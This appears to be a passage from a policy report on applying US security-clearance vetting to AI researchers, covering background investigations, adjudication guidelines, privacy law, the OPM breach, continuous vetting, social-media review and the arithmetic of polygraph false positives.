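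Investigators then compare her answers with criminal, credit, court, employment and education records. If she has frozen her credit file to prevent identity theft, she should lift the freeze or risk delay. Investigators may contact her current employer even if she has asked them not to. They may also check federal records on her partner and immediate family, who are not applying for clearances themselves.

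For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview her and people who know her. She has to name a neighbour, landlord or other acquaintance for each address of the past three years, and someone who knew her at any school she attended in that time. Investigators can also find neighbours she did not name. ClearanceJobs describes an awkward moment in such a visit, when a neighbour who doesn't recognise an applicant's name asks whether he was the black man across the street. The investigator doesn't know, because the form does not record race. Investigators may tell the people they interview why they are asking, so her neighbours will probably learn that the government is vetting her.

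Interviews can reveal things that records do not, such as a false employment history or an undisclosed second job. They can also collect gossip from people who dislike the applicant. The guidelines allow adjudicators to discount unsubstantiated information, but it may stay in the file.

If she gets the clearance, she must submit an updated questionnaire and new releases every five years, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). For contractors like her, these updates and continuous vetting have replaced the full reinvestigations that DCSA used to conduct every few years.

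### How adjudicators weigh the file

SEAD 4 remains the government-wide standard in 2026. Its thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each lists facts that could raise a concern and facts that could reduce it. For example, an unpaid debt raises a concern, but the applicant can reduce it by showing that she lost her job and has kept to a repayment plan.

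Adjudicators make a "whole-person" judgement, weighing favourable and unfavourable information from across someone's life. They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago and how often it happened, how old the person was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. They use no points system, and no fixed amount of debt or number of drug-free months settles a case. This lets them treat a student's mistake differently from a recent habit, but it also makes outcomes hard to predict, and two careful officials could reach different decisions on the same file.

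The government grants eligibility only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Doubt therefore counts against the applicant, unlike in a criminal trial. The reasoning is that one bad decision could do enormous damage, whereas turning away a trustworthy person usually does the government little harm because it can hire someone else. That is less true in AI research, where few people may be able to do a particular job and a denial could push one of them towards a foreign competitor.

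An adjudicator who has concerns can still grant a clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. Refusing to cooperate normally leads to denial. Lying can also lead to denial, and a deliberate false statement on the form is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Walsh and colleagues warn that hiding drug use can cause more trouble than the use itself.

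The guidelines also cover "sensitive positions", whose holders could seriously harm national security because of the nature of the job, even if they never see a classified document. Such a position must be within a federal agency or support one. An agency might therefore apply SEAD 4 to engineers who maintain its unclassified AI systems, but the directive gives it no power over staff on a company's purely private research.

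### Guidelines likely to matter for AI researchers

Drugs are an obvious problem for a workforce centred on California, because marijuana remains illegal under federal law. A statute called the Bond Amendment forbids agencies to clear anyone who is currently an unlawful user of a controlled substance, and no official can waive the ban. The ban does not cover past use, so the engineer can point to four months without cannabis and sign a statement that she will not use it again, although some agencies may want a longer gap. Taking someone else's prescription stimulants also counts as misuse. Walsh and colleagues note that living with someone who uses illegal drugs, including marijuana, can raise a concern, so her partner's habits could matter too.

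Shares in a private AI company are not a problem in themselves. Sudden wealth attracts attention only if the applicant can't explain it, and pay records or a share sale would normally account for it. Tax is more likely to cause trouble. An employee who exercises stock options can owe a large tax bill on shares she is not yet allowed to sell, and failure to pay federal tax is a listed concern. The Canadian start-up comes under the foreign influence guideline, because a substantial interest in a foreign business can create a conflict of interest. Its value, its location in Canada and her remaining role in it would all matter. Foreign relatives and colleagues are a bigger issue for this workforce, because so many researchers come from abroad.

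The engineer's therapy should not count against her. Since 2016, applicants have not had to report all mental-health treatment on Form 86, and SEAD 4 forbids adjudicators to draw a negative inference from counselling alone. They can consider a hospital stay, a clinician's opinion that a condition may impair judgement, or a failure to follow prescribed treatment. The government narrowed the questions so that people would not avoid care for fear of losing a clearance. That fear may persist, especially among researchers who know the system only by reputation.

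The guidelines on protected information and computers are especially relevant to the AI industry. They cover an employer's proprietary information as well as government secrets, so an engineer who copied code to a personal account before changing jobs would have to explain it. Linwei Ding's uploads of Google's files would have raised a concern under both guidelines. Unauthorised access to a system could also count against security researchers, even if they meant to report the flaw.

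The guideline on outside activities lists paid or volunteer work for any organisation that analyses, discusses or publishes on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Many AI researchers advise think tanks or write for policy publications, and some volunteer for groups that campaign for stricter regulation. The government worries that they might disclose secrets by accident or face a conflict of interest. A security office can approve such work, but a researcher might find it easier to stop speaking publicly than to keep asking for permission.

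### How many applicants fail

The government does not regularly publish a single denial rate. Commonly quoted figures for the Defense Department, which decides most cases, are between 1 and 3 per cent. Some intelligence agencies, which use polygraph tests and stricter screening, have reported rates above 5 per cent in some years. Revocations affect fewer than one in a hundred clearance holders in a typical year.

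Two per cent would mean 10 people in the narrow case of 500 researchers, 100 in the laboratory case of 5,000 and 600 in the broad case of 30,000. These figures probably understate how many people would lose work. Some never apply because they expect to fail. Others withdraw, or lose their sponsor when an employer gets tired of waiting. Their cases close without a denial.

People who now seek clearances know that the job requires one, and many have avoided drugs for years or come from military families. A requirement for existing AI staff would cover people who had never planned for one. They should have fewer unpaid debts than the average applicant because their salaries are high, but they probably have more foreign ties and more recent legal cannabis use.

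Financial problems are the most common ground in the published decisions on contractors' appeals. Personal conduct, which includes lying on the form, is also frequent, as are drugs, crime and foreign influence. Personal conduct often appears alongside another ground because someone who hides a debt, for example, raises both concerns. These decisions cover only people who contested their cases, so they may not reflect denials as a whole.

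### *NASA v. Nelson*

Scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory challenged a milder version of this process and lost. The laboratory designs spacecraft for NASA, but the California Institute of Technology runs it and employs its staff. After a 2004 presidential directive on identity cards for federal facilities, the government extended its standard background checks to long-term contractors. In 2007 the institute told laboratory staff that anyone who did not complete the check would lose access to the laboratory and therefore their job.

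Twenty-eight employees who did non-sensitive work, some of whom had been at the laboratory for decades, sued to stop the checks. They objected to a question about whether people who had used illegal drugs in the past year had received treatment or counselling. They also objected to a form on which the government asks former employers, landlords and references for any adverse information about a person's finances, mental stability, behaviour or "other matters". A federal appeals court sided with the employees and blocked the checks.

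The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in 2011. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some right to keep personal information private, but found the questions reasonable. The government has more freedom when managing its own workforce than when regulating the public, and contractors at the laboratory did much the same work as civil servants. Private employers also ask similar open-ended questions. The Court did not require the government to prove that each question was necessary or that no less intrusive one would work. It accepted that the treatment question could help applicants by distinguishing those who were addressing a drug problem from those who weren't.

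The Court also relied on the Privacy Act, which limits what agencies can do with the answers. The employees had pointed out that the government might not keep their files safe, but Alito replied that "the mere possibility that security measures will fail" did not justify a broad attack on collecting information. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have gone further and held that there is no constitutional right to informational privacy.

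The majority left that question open. It did not rule on the criteria NASA would use to judge the answers, and the form in the case was far shorter than Form 86. The decision would make it very hard for staff on a government contract to object to ordinary questions about their reliability. But it rests heavily on the government's role as an employer and manager. If Congress required a Form 86 from engineers who do only private research for a private company, they could argue that the government was acting as a regulator rather than an employer, and a court would have to decide how much that difference matters.

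### What the Privacy Act protects

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to protect the personal information they keep, and to keep only what is relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose. Agencies generally cannot disclose a person's file without that person's written consent. People can ask to see their files and to have mistakes corrected. DCSA has a form for these requests, and the Defense Department was revising it in early 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *DoD Refines Form for Peeking at Your Security Clearance Files* (2026).

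The exceptions are large. An agency can share a file for any "routine use" it has announced in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The instructions on Form 86 list more than two dozen such uses. Officials may give an applicant's answers to intelligence agencies, to police in the United States or abroad if they suspect a crime, and to other agencies that are deciding on a contract, licence or grant. They do not have to tell the applicant beforehand. Agencies can also withhold from the applicant classified material and anything that would identify a source to whom investigators promised confidentiality. The engineer might therefore learn that someone had questioned her honesty, but not who.

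A person harmed by a breach of the Privacy Act can sue, but usually has to prove that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that damages under the Act cover financial losses but not distress, so someone whose psychiatric history leaked could suffer badly and recover nothing under it.

The Act covers only US citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out researchers on temporary visas. It also generally does not cover a company's own files. If AI companies copied the government's questionnaire for unclassified work, their staff would depend on employment law and state privacy law for protection. Even on a classified project, the company's security office may see what an employee writes on the government's form, so employees could be disclosing their debts and police records to colleagues.

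### The 2015 breach

OPM held most federal investigation files in the early 2010s. Hackers copied many of them in 2014, and the agency discovered the theft in 2015. That July it announced that they had taken the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of these people had applied for a background investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. A separate theft of personnel records affected 4.2 million people, many of whom were also in the investigation files.

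American officials attributed the theft to hackers linked to the Chinese government, which denied responsibility. OPM's director resigned. In 2022 the government and a contractor settled a lawsuit for $63 million, which went to people who could show financial loss, but victims could not replace their fingerprints or make their secrets private again. According to OPM's *Notice of Submission for Approval*, a federal employees' union and a privacy group later questioned whether the agency could secure the answers on another of its vetting forms.

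The stolen forms would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service because they describe people's debts, affairs, illnesses and relatives abroad, the weaknesses that investigators look for. A missing file can also reveal that someone is an intelligence officer. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing because China could identify them by checking which embassy staff were missing from the stolen State Department files.

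Foreign spies already target AI researchers, and a clearance requirement would put the researchers' most sensitive personal details in a government database. A foreign intelligence service can find many of their names on papers and professional networking sites, but it cannot easily find out who owes back taxes or has a brother in Shanghai. The records would also help it identify who has access to a secret project.

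The government has improved its security since 2015, and DCSA took over most investigations in 2019. But the Performance Accountability Council describes a continuing effort to consolidate vetting records into a single repository. This should speed up checks, though it could make a successful attack more damaging. The risk also lasts a long time, because the form is a permanent record. If the chance of a major theft were 1 per cent a year, to take a hypothetical figure, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 18 per cent.

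## Continuous vetting and social-media review

Once the engineer in San Francisco has her Top Secret clearance, DCSA enrols her in continuous vetting for as long as she stays eligible. Jones reports in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that in 2017 the old reinvestigations took place every six years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

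By then, continuous vetting covered 78 per cent of everyone the government vets, including people without clearances. ClearanceJobs, citing a DCSA official at a September meeting, reports that about 984,000 company employees were enrolled. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) gives 948,000 for the same presentation, so one of the two has probably swapped two digits. Both say this was about a quarter of the total, which implies roughly four million people. Enrolling 5,000 laboratory staff would increase the industry figure by only half a per cent, and enrolling 30,000 researchers by 3 per cent. Computers could easily run the extra checks, but people would have to deal with the results.

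### The records and Rap Back

Officials have described seven categories of records: terrorism, criminal activity, suspicious financial transactions, credit, foreign travel, public records such as lawsuits, and the person's existing clearance file. Jones found that published lists of the exact databases contradict each other. Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non sensitive federal workforce* quotes an official who wants to learn about "bad debt" when it happens, partly so the agency can work with people who have had, for example, an unexpected medical bill.

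DCSA increasingly learns of arrests through an FBI service called Rap Back. The FBI keeps an enrolled person's fingerprints and compares them with new ones in its database. If police in Oakland arrest the engineer and take her fingerprints, the FBI can notify DCSA almost at once. Matching fingerprints also avoids most of the mix-ups that come from matching names. But an arrest may not lead to a conviction, and DCSA could still receive a notice about a researcher whom police detain at a protest and release without charge.

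DCSA (2026) began extending Rap Back to the wider industry workforce on 1 April 2026, starting with people whose fingerprints it had taken since May 2018. People whose prints the FBI has held since June 2010 come next, followed by everyone else, whose employers may have to pay for new fingerprints. Companies must give staff a notice about the programme, but staff don't have to sign it. The contractor SAIC (2026) told its cleared staff that enrolment was mandatory and that it aimed to finish by the end of 2027. It relies on the permission they gave when they first applied for a clearance.

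### What happens after an alert

Suppose a credit bureau reports that the engineer is four months behind on a loan. A reviewer first has to check whether the debt is hers, whether she has already reported it, and whether it matters under the adjudicative guidelines. If the loan belongs to someone with a similar name, the matter should end there. Otherwise DCSA may ask her or her company's security officer for an explanation and documents.

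Many problems can be resolved at this stage, for instance with a repayment plan. Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting clearance process still plagued by problems* says the aim is to deal with an issue before it grows, by working with the person or, in some cases, suspending or revoking the clearance. *What DCSA Actually Does* explains that DCSA can suspend a contractor mid-project, whereas permanent removal starts with a formal Statement of Reasons, which the contractor can contest. A suspended engineer may lose months of work even if she gets her clearance back.

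An unresolved alert can do harm even without a suspension. According to ClearanceJobs, company representatives told DCSA in September that employees with open cases were still working in trusted positions but could not move to a new contract or programme. That could be a serious problem in an AI laboratory that reorganises its teams every few months. The representatives also complained that DCSA sometimes contacts employees directly and involves the security officer only later. DCSA has trouble finding people who have changed jobs.

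### How many alerts to expect

The government's quarterly charts separate alerts about things already reported, by the person or someone else, from alerts that contain new information. The latest chart is in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, but its bars have no numbers. Jones estimated the number of new alerts by measuring the bars in an earlier edition against the chart's scale, and got about 125,000 for July to September 2025, 50,000 for the following quarter and 53,000 for the first quarter of 2026. Czyz (2026) says in *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that the volume needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 by spring 2025. Nobody has published an explanation for the later drop.

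The council's report for the last quarter of 2025 gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people enrolled in continuous vetting. This fits Jones's measurement, since 50,000 alerts at that rate imply about 4.4 million people enrolled. The rate for the peak quarter was much higher. If about four million people were enrolled then, 125,000 alerts would be roughly 3.1 per hundred.

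| Case | People | New alerts per quarter at 1.13 per hundred | New alerts per year at that rate | New alerts per quarter at the peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 500 | 6 | 23 | 16 |
| Laboratory | 5,000 | 57 | 226 | 155 |
| Broad | 30,000 | 339 | 1,356 | 930 |

Over five years, the lower rate adds up to about 23 alerts per hundred people. Fewer than 23 people would be affected, because some generate several alerts. AI researchers may have fewer bad debts than average but more foreign travel. The official rate includes employees without clearances, who undergo fewer checks, so the rate for clearance holders could be higher.

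Most continuous-vetting alerts are probably minor. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and rated 92 per cent of them low risk, 6 per cent medium and 2 per cent high. Slides published by NISPPAC (2026), the government's advisory committee on classified work in industry, show about 337,000 DHS enrolments. With that many people enrolled, the quarter's alerts would average about 1.5 per person, more than a hundred times the official rate, so DHS is evidently counting raw matches that the council's figures leave out.

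DCSA does not publish what its alerts are about, how long they take to resolve or how many end with no action. The number that end with no action would be the most useful for judging the burden on innocent people. DHS gives some figures for the time involved, but they vary widely. Jamison reports an average review of 13 days, while the slides from March show averages of between 31 and 71 days to adjudicate an alert. DCSA's backlog of cases that need further investigation tripled to 27,000 in spring 2026. The published figures may be unreliable, because GAO found that more than 60 per cent of the clearance data it reviewed for fiscal year 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete.

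### The duty to report travel and contacts

Clearance holders must also report on themselves, and Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, lists what they must disclose. In Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting*, an official explains that checks were automated partly because people had forgotten to report marriages, foreign travel, arrests and money problems. Clearance holders must still report these matters themselves, and Jones points out that an alert looks worse if the person did not mention the matter first.

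Suppose in one year the engineer goes to conferences in Vancouver, Vienna and Seoul, visits friends in Toronto, and writes papers with 14 people who are not US citizens. Travel under her government contract follows the agency's own rules, but her conference trips, as ordinary company business, would probably count as unofficial travel. She would have to submit an itinerary before each one and report any changes within five business days of her return. The directive also calls for approval before she leaves, although agencies apply this differently to contractors.

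Whether the engineer must report a contact depends on the relationship. She need not report people she meets casually in public, and normally need not report co-authors she knows only from video calls and shared drafts. She must report a continuing association that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy. If two of the 14 co-authors have become close friends, she reports them once, and again only if the relationship changes significantly.

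The directive also covers any contact with a foreign national that involves an "exchange of personal information", which is much harder to apply. Over dinner in Seoul, a foreign co-author might tell an engineer about a divorce, and she might mention her anxiety. If she is cautious, she could report the conversation, but she might have a dozen like it during a week-long conference. She could also stop going to the dinners, where many collaborations begin. The rule also applies when she isn't travelling, so she might have to report a friendship with a non-citizen at the next desk even though she doesn't have to report their work together.

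Someone with a Top Secret clearance has to report more than someone with a Secret one, including involvement in a foreign business, a foreign bank account, a non-citizen who shares their home for more than 30 days, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. The engineer may therefore have to report her stake in the Canadian start-up if her role there changes. Employees of AI companies sometimes sell shares worth far more than $10,000, and it isn't obvious whether a sale the company organises every year is "unusual".

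The paperwork is manageable. If 5,000 laboratory staff each made three reportable trips a year and spent 20 minutes on each report, the reports would take 5,000 hours a year, or one hour per person. Uncertainty about friendships is probably a greater burden.

Clearance holders must also report certain behaviour by other people, including heavy drinking, unexplained wealth, misuse of computers and apparent mental-health problems that might affect a colleague's ability to protect secrets. These reports can reveal warning signs that no database contains, but the requirement could also make the engineer reluctant to tell a cleared colleague that she is struggling.

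### What officials may read online

Directive 5, issued in 2016, allows, but does not require, agencies to collect public social-media posts in background investigations and adjudications. The posts must be relevant to the adjudicative guidelines. Agencies cannot ask for a password, make someone log in while an investigator watches, or send a friend request to see private posts. They cannot ask a third party to get around someone's privacy settings. They must corroborate what they find before acting against anyone.

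Social media was not a routine part of continuous vetting in 2023, and it is unclear how much that has changed. The council's current description of continuous vetting mentions automated record checks, information from the person's agency and follow-up investigations, but not social media. Directive 5 binds government agencies, so a company that did its own vetting would not have to follow it. California, though, forbids most employers from demanding an employee's personal social-media password.

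The best public evidence on how well such reviews work comes from immigration screening. *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor*, a 2017 audit by the DHS inspector general, found that the department had run several pilots without defining what would count as success, so it could not tell from the pilots whether the screening was worth expanding. In one pilot, the immigration service tested software from the Pentagon's research agency. The software often failed to match accounts to applicants with much confidence, and officials concluded that searching by hand worked better.

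*Social Media Monitoring* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2019) discusses a late 2016 briefing in which the immigration service also described its results to the incoming administration. Even when other checks had marked an applicant as a possible threat, the applicant's posts showed no clear link to a security concern. Reviewers struggled to tell whether accounts were genuine and what posts meant in context. These applicants were foreign and many wrote in other languages, so reviewers might do better with American engineers who post under their own names. However, many AI researchers use pseudonyms, which make it hard to confirm who owns an account.

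Jokes are another source of error. In 2012 border officials in Los Angeles held a British tourist and sent him home after he tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", by which he meant have a good time. AI researchers often write things that look alarming out of context. For example, someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour might post that she finally got one to steal its own weights.

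Software can add its own biases. Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers of the time were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A current language model would interpret slang and jokes much better than those classifiers, but it still could not determine from a post alone who controls an anonymous account.

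### Whether monitoring changes what people read and say

Several studies used Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about the scale of NSA surveillance as a natural experiment. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, but afterwards they fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and continued to decline. Page views do not show who stopped reading or why, and they also change with the news.

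In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble, then compared Google searches for those terms in 11 countries before and after June 2013. Americans searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the government. The drop was only a few per cent, but the ratings make it easier to attribute to fear of surveillance than a fall in traffic to a handful of articles would be.

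Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) reports an experiment with 255 participants. She reminded some participants, chosen at random, that the government monitors online activity, then showed everyone a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder mainly made people who thought surveillance was justified less willing to express a minority opinion. The study took place in a single session and measured what people said they would do.

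Writers have reported larger effects. In a 2013 survey of 520 American writers by the free-expression group PEN America, 28 per cent said they had cut back on or avoided social media because of surveillance, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. The respondents were members of PEN, which campaigns on the issue, so they may have been unusually worried.

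None of this research followed people before and after they received a clearance. Surveillance poses a remote risk to most people, whereas a researcher could lose her job, which suggests a stronger effect on researchers. However, clearance holders have agreed to the checks and know roughly what officials look for.

An episode from 2010 suggests that vetting can discourage speech before anyone applies. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables, the careers office at Columbia University's school of international affairs passed on a warning that students who might want government jobs should not link to the cables or comment on them on social media. The school's dean later said that students were free to discuss them. If AI companies required clearances, doctoral students might become careful about criticising government AI policy, even if officials never punished anyone for it.

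### What earlier warnings can prevent

The security case for continuous checks is strong when a problem leaves a record. In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him twice since he received the clearance, but his next reinvestigation was years away. The FBI's Rap Back service might have told officials about such arrests within days.

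The government's review after the shooting described an Army trial of automated record checks on 3,370 people. The checks found unreported adverse information about 731 of them (21.7 per cent). For 99 people (about 3 per cent), the information was serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke their clearances. This is a substantial yield, but the checks found problems such as debt, drugs and domestic abuse, and are not known to have found a spy.

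DCSA estimates that continuous vetting now reveals problems in high-risk positions three years earlier on average. That is about what one would expect with a six-year reinvestigation cycle, because if a problem can begin at any time in the cycle, the next reinvestigation would be three years away on average. Finding problems earlier is still valuable because it gives people less time to do damage and more chance to get help.

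Most of the warnings about Jack Teixeira were not in any database. Teixeira was a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, in chat groups on Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Jack Teixeira received a security clearance even though his school had suspended him in 2018 after classmates heard him talk about guns and petrol bombs, and local police had at first refused him a firearms permit. The Air Force inspector general found that colleagues later saw him taking notes on classified intelligence and looking at material he did not need for his job. Supervisors told him to stop in September and October 2022, but someone caught him again in January 2023. At least three people in his unit knew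 of as many as four such incidents but did not fully report them, and some feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a proper report could have ended his leak of classified documents several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Checks of credit and arrest records would probably have missed all of this. A review of public social media might not have helped much either, since he shared many of the documents in a small, invitation-only group that Directive 5 would have kept investigators out of. The most useful evidence was what his colleagues had seen and what he had opened on classified computers. His colleagues already had a duty to report what they saw, but it failed because people were afraid of what a report would do to him. Heavier penalties for minor problems could make that fear worse. An AI company could log who opens which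 files without needing to know anything about an employee's debts or friends.

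## Polygraph tests and the arithmetic of false positives

Automated checks find only what someone has recorded. To learn what people have done in secret, intelligence agencies also question them while a polygraph measures their physical reactions. An ordinary Secret or Top Secret clearance does not require this test, but the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and several other agencies require it for most jobs that involve their secrets. Elsewhere in the Defense Department, only people in certain highly sensitive programmes must take it. If the NSA sponsored the San Francisco engineer's cryptography project, she would probably face a polygraph test as well as a background investigation.

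### What the machine measures

A polygraph charts a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during a series of yes-or-no questions. An examiner then infers from the charts whether the person was lying. The polygraph itself does not detect lies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* points out.

In the most common polygraph format, the examiner mixes questions about the matter under investigation with comparison questions that make most people a little uneasy, such as whether they have ever lied to a friend. In theory, truthful people react more strongly to the comparison questions, and liars to the questions about the investigation. But a truthful engineer may well react most to a question about spying, because she knows her job depends on the answer.

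A polygraph test works best when it concerns a known event. If a file disappeared yesterday, the examiner can ask "Did you take the file home?", and the person knows whether a denial is true. In screening, there is no known event, so the examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed protected information. Suppose an engineer once told a former colleague over lunch roughly how many chips her company used. She may not know whether that counts, and she could feel dishonest while giving an answer that the examiner would consider true. Screening job applicants requires a further inference, because the agency wants to predict spying from answers about other things, such as past drug use.

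### The 2003 review

The Energy Department commissioned the best-known assessment of the evidence, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), while many scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories were objecting to the tests. The council's committee found 57 studies good enough to analyse. Fifty were laboratory studies, usually of students, military trainees or other volunteers, some of whom committed a mock crime and then denied it. The other seven used files from real investigations. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that the main American science funders normally require.

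The committee gave each set of results an accuracy index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. Tossing a coin would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. However, the National Research Council reports that when researchers set the test to wrongly flag about 10 per cent of truthful people, the share of liars it caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent across studies.

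These results are far better than chance, but the committee thought they overstated the polygraph's accuracy, even for tests about known events. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose, and researchers test them under ideal conditions. In real investigations, the examiner often knows the other evidence, which can influence the questioning and the result.

There was much less evidence on screening. Only four of the 57 studies simulated it, by asking general questions of people the researchers had told to commit a particular act. One tested the method the Energy Department used on its own staff. The method caught about 85 per cent of the liars and cleared about 78 per cent of the truthful people. But when truthful people failed, examiners could look for an innocent explanation and drop them from the study, so the true rate of false positives was probably higher. In another experiment,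 examiners missed 66 per cent of the guilty.

The committee found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The questions were about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which have little in common with spying. The tests had an accuracy index of 0.81, but the study did not meet the committee's minimum standards.

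Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The committee cites evidence that truthful people can react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think they are guilty. In one set of tests from a Defense Department training school, truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white ones, although another set from the school showed no reliable difference. The committee considered this research too limited to settle the question. Any such effect would be especially important for AI researchers with family in China, who might arrive at the test expecting suspicion.

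The committee illustrated this with a hypothetical screening of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought polygraph screening could achieve. An agency can make the test more sensitive by treating weaker reactions as signs of lying, or more lenient by requiring stronger ones.

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail |
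|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The committee concluded that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in screening employees. An agency that used it anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as the basis for an employment decision. Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate one, and no such test exists to follow a polygraph.

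### How many of the people who fail are guilty

The engineer would want to know how likely it is that someone who fails is really a spy. This is the test's positive predictive value, and it depends on three quantities:

**PPV = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))**

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of the screened population who are insiders. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of insiders whom the test flags, and the false positive rate, *f*, is the share of trustworthy people whom it flags. The numerator is the share of everyone screened who are insiders and whom the test flags. The denominator is the share whom the test flags, whether or not they are insiders.

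In the committee's example, *b* is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001. On the sensitive setting, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 1,598 out of 9,990, or about 0.16. The formula gives 0.005, so only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. On the lenient setting, about one in 20 people who fail is a spy, but most of the spies pass.

Suppose 10 of the 30,000 machine-learning researchers in the broad case are insiders working for a foreign government. If the test performed as it does in the committee's table, the sensitive setting would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 4,797 other people. The lenient setting would catch 2 and wrongly flag about 117. An agency that chose the sensitive setting would have to investigate about 600 people for every insider it found, or lose almost a sixth of the workforce.

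In the narrow case of 500 people with one insider, the sensitive setting has an 80 per cent chance of catching that person and wrongly flags about 80 others. This is more manageable, but 80 people could be most of the staff who understand a particular system. The lenient setting flags only two innocent people but has only a 20 per cent chance of catching the insider.

These base rates are assumptions, because nobody knows the true ones. Known cases suggest that spying is even rarer among people the government already vets. A Defense Department research centre counted 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. If each spied for ten years and investigators caught only one spy in ten, about 300 spies would be active at any time, or about one in 13,000 of the roughly four million people under continuous vetting. This estimate includes some people who held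 no clearance. The rate for AI researchers could be much higher, however, because foreign governments may try harder to recruit at a leading AI laboratory than at an average government office.

The next table shows how the positive predictive value changes with the base rate if the test's own performance stays the same.

| Base rate | What it could describe | PPV, sensitive setting | PPV, lenient setting |
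|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Twenty people could open a stolen file, and one of them took it | 21% | 73% |
| 1 in 500 | Narrow case with one insider | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | The committee's example | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | Broad case with ten insiders | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 in 13,000 | The rough estimate from known spies | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Most people who fail the polygraph would be spies only if spies made up more than one in six of those tested on the sensitive setting, or about one in fifty on the lenient setting. No AI company is likely to have that many spies. But the share of guilty people among those tested can be that high in an investigation of a particular theft, because access logs may narrow the suspects to a handful before anyone takes a test.

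### Other screens for rare conduct

The formula applies to any search for something rare, including alerts from continuous vetting and software that looks for suspicious posts or downloads. Suppose an AI company's monitoring software caught 95 per cent of insiders and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of other staff, far better than any polygraph. In the broad case, it would flag nine or ten insiders and about 300 innocent people, so roughly 97 per cent of its warnings would be false.

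Such software could still be very useful because its warnings are easy to check. If it reports that an engineer copied a large file at midnight, a reviewer can see what the file was and ask her manager whether she needed it. Most false alarms might take a few minutes to clear up. A failed polygraph test gives the reviewer only a reaction on a chart, and there may be no evidence that could clear an innocent engineer. She could remain under suspicion for months while investigators look for evidence against her.

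Agencies could also combine several methods, as doctors do. Suppose a second check caught 80 per cent of real spies and wrongly implicated only 5 per cent of loyal people. If its errors were unrelated to the polygraph's, using it on everyone who failed the sensitive test in the committee's example would leave about 6 spies and 80 loyal employees under suspicion. That would be a great improvement, but it requires a good second check. The committee thought such combinations were promising in theory but found no serious research on them for security screening.

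### Later research and known spies

In their 2019 review, *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, the psychologists Iacono and Ben-Shakhar examined the research published since the committee's work. Their review concerned criminal investigations, where the evidence for the polygraph is strongest. They concluded that the quality of research had changed little and that the main findings of 2003 still stood.

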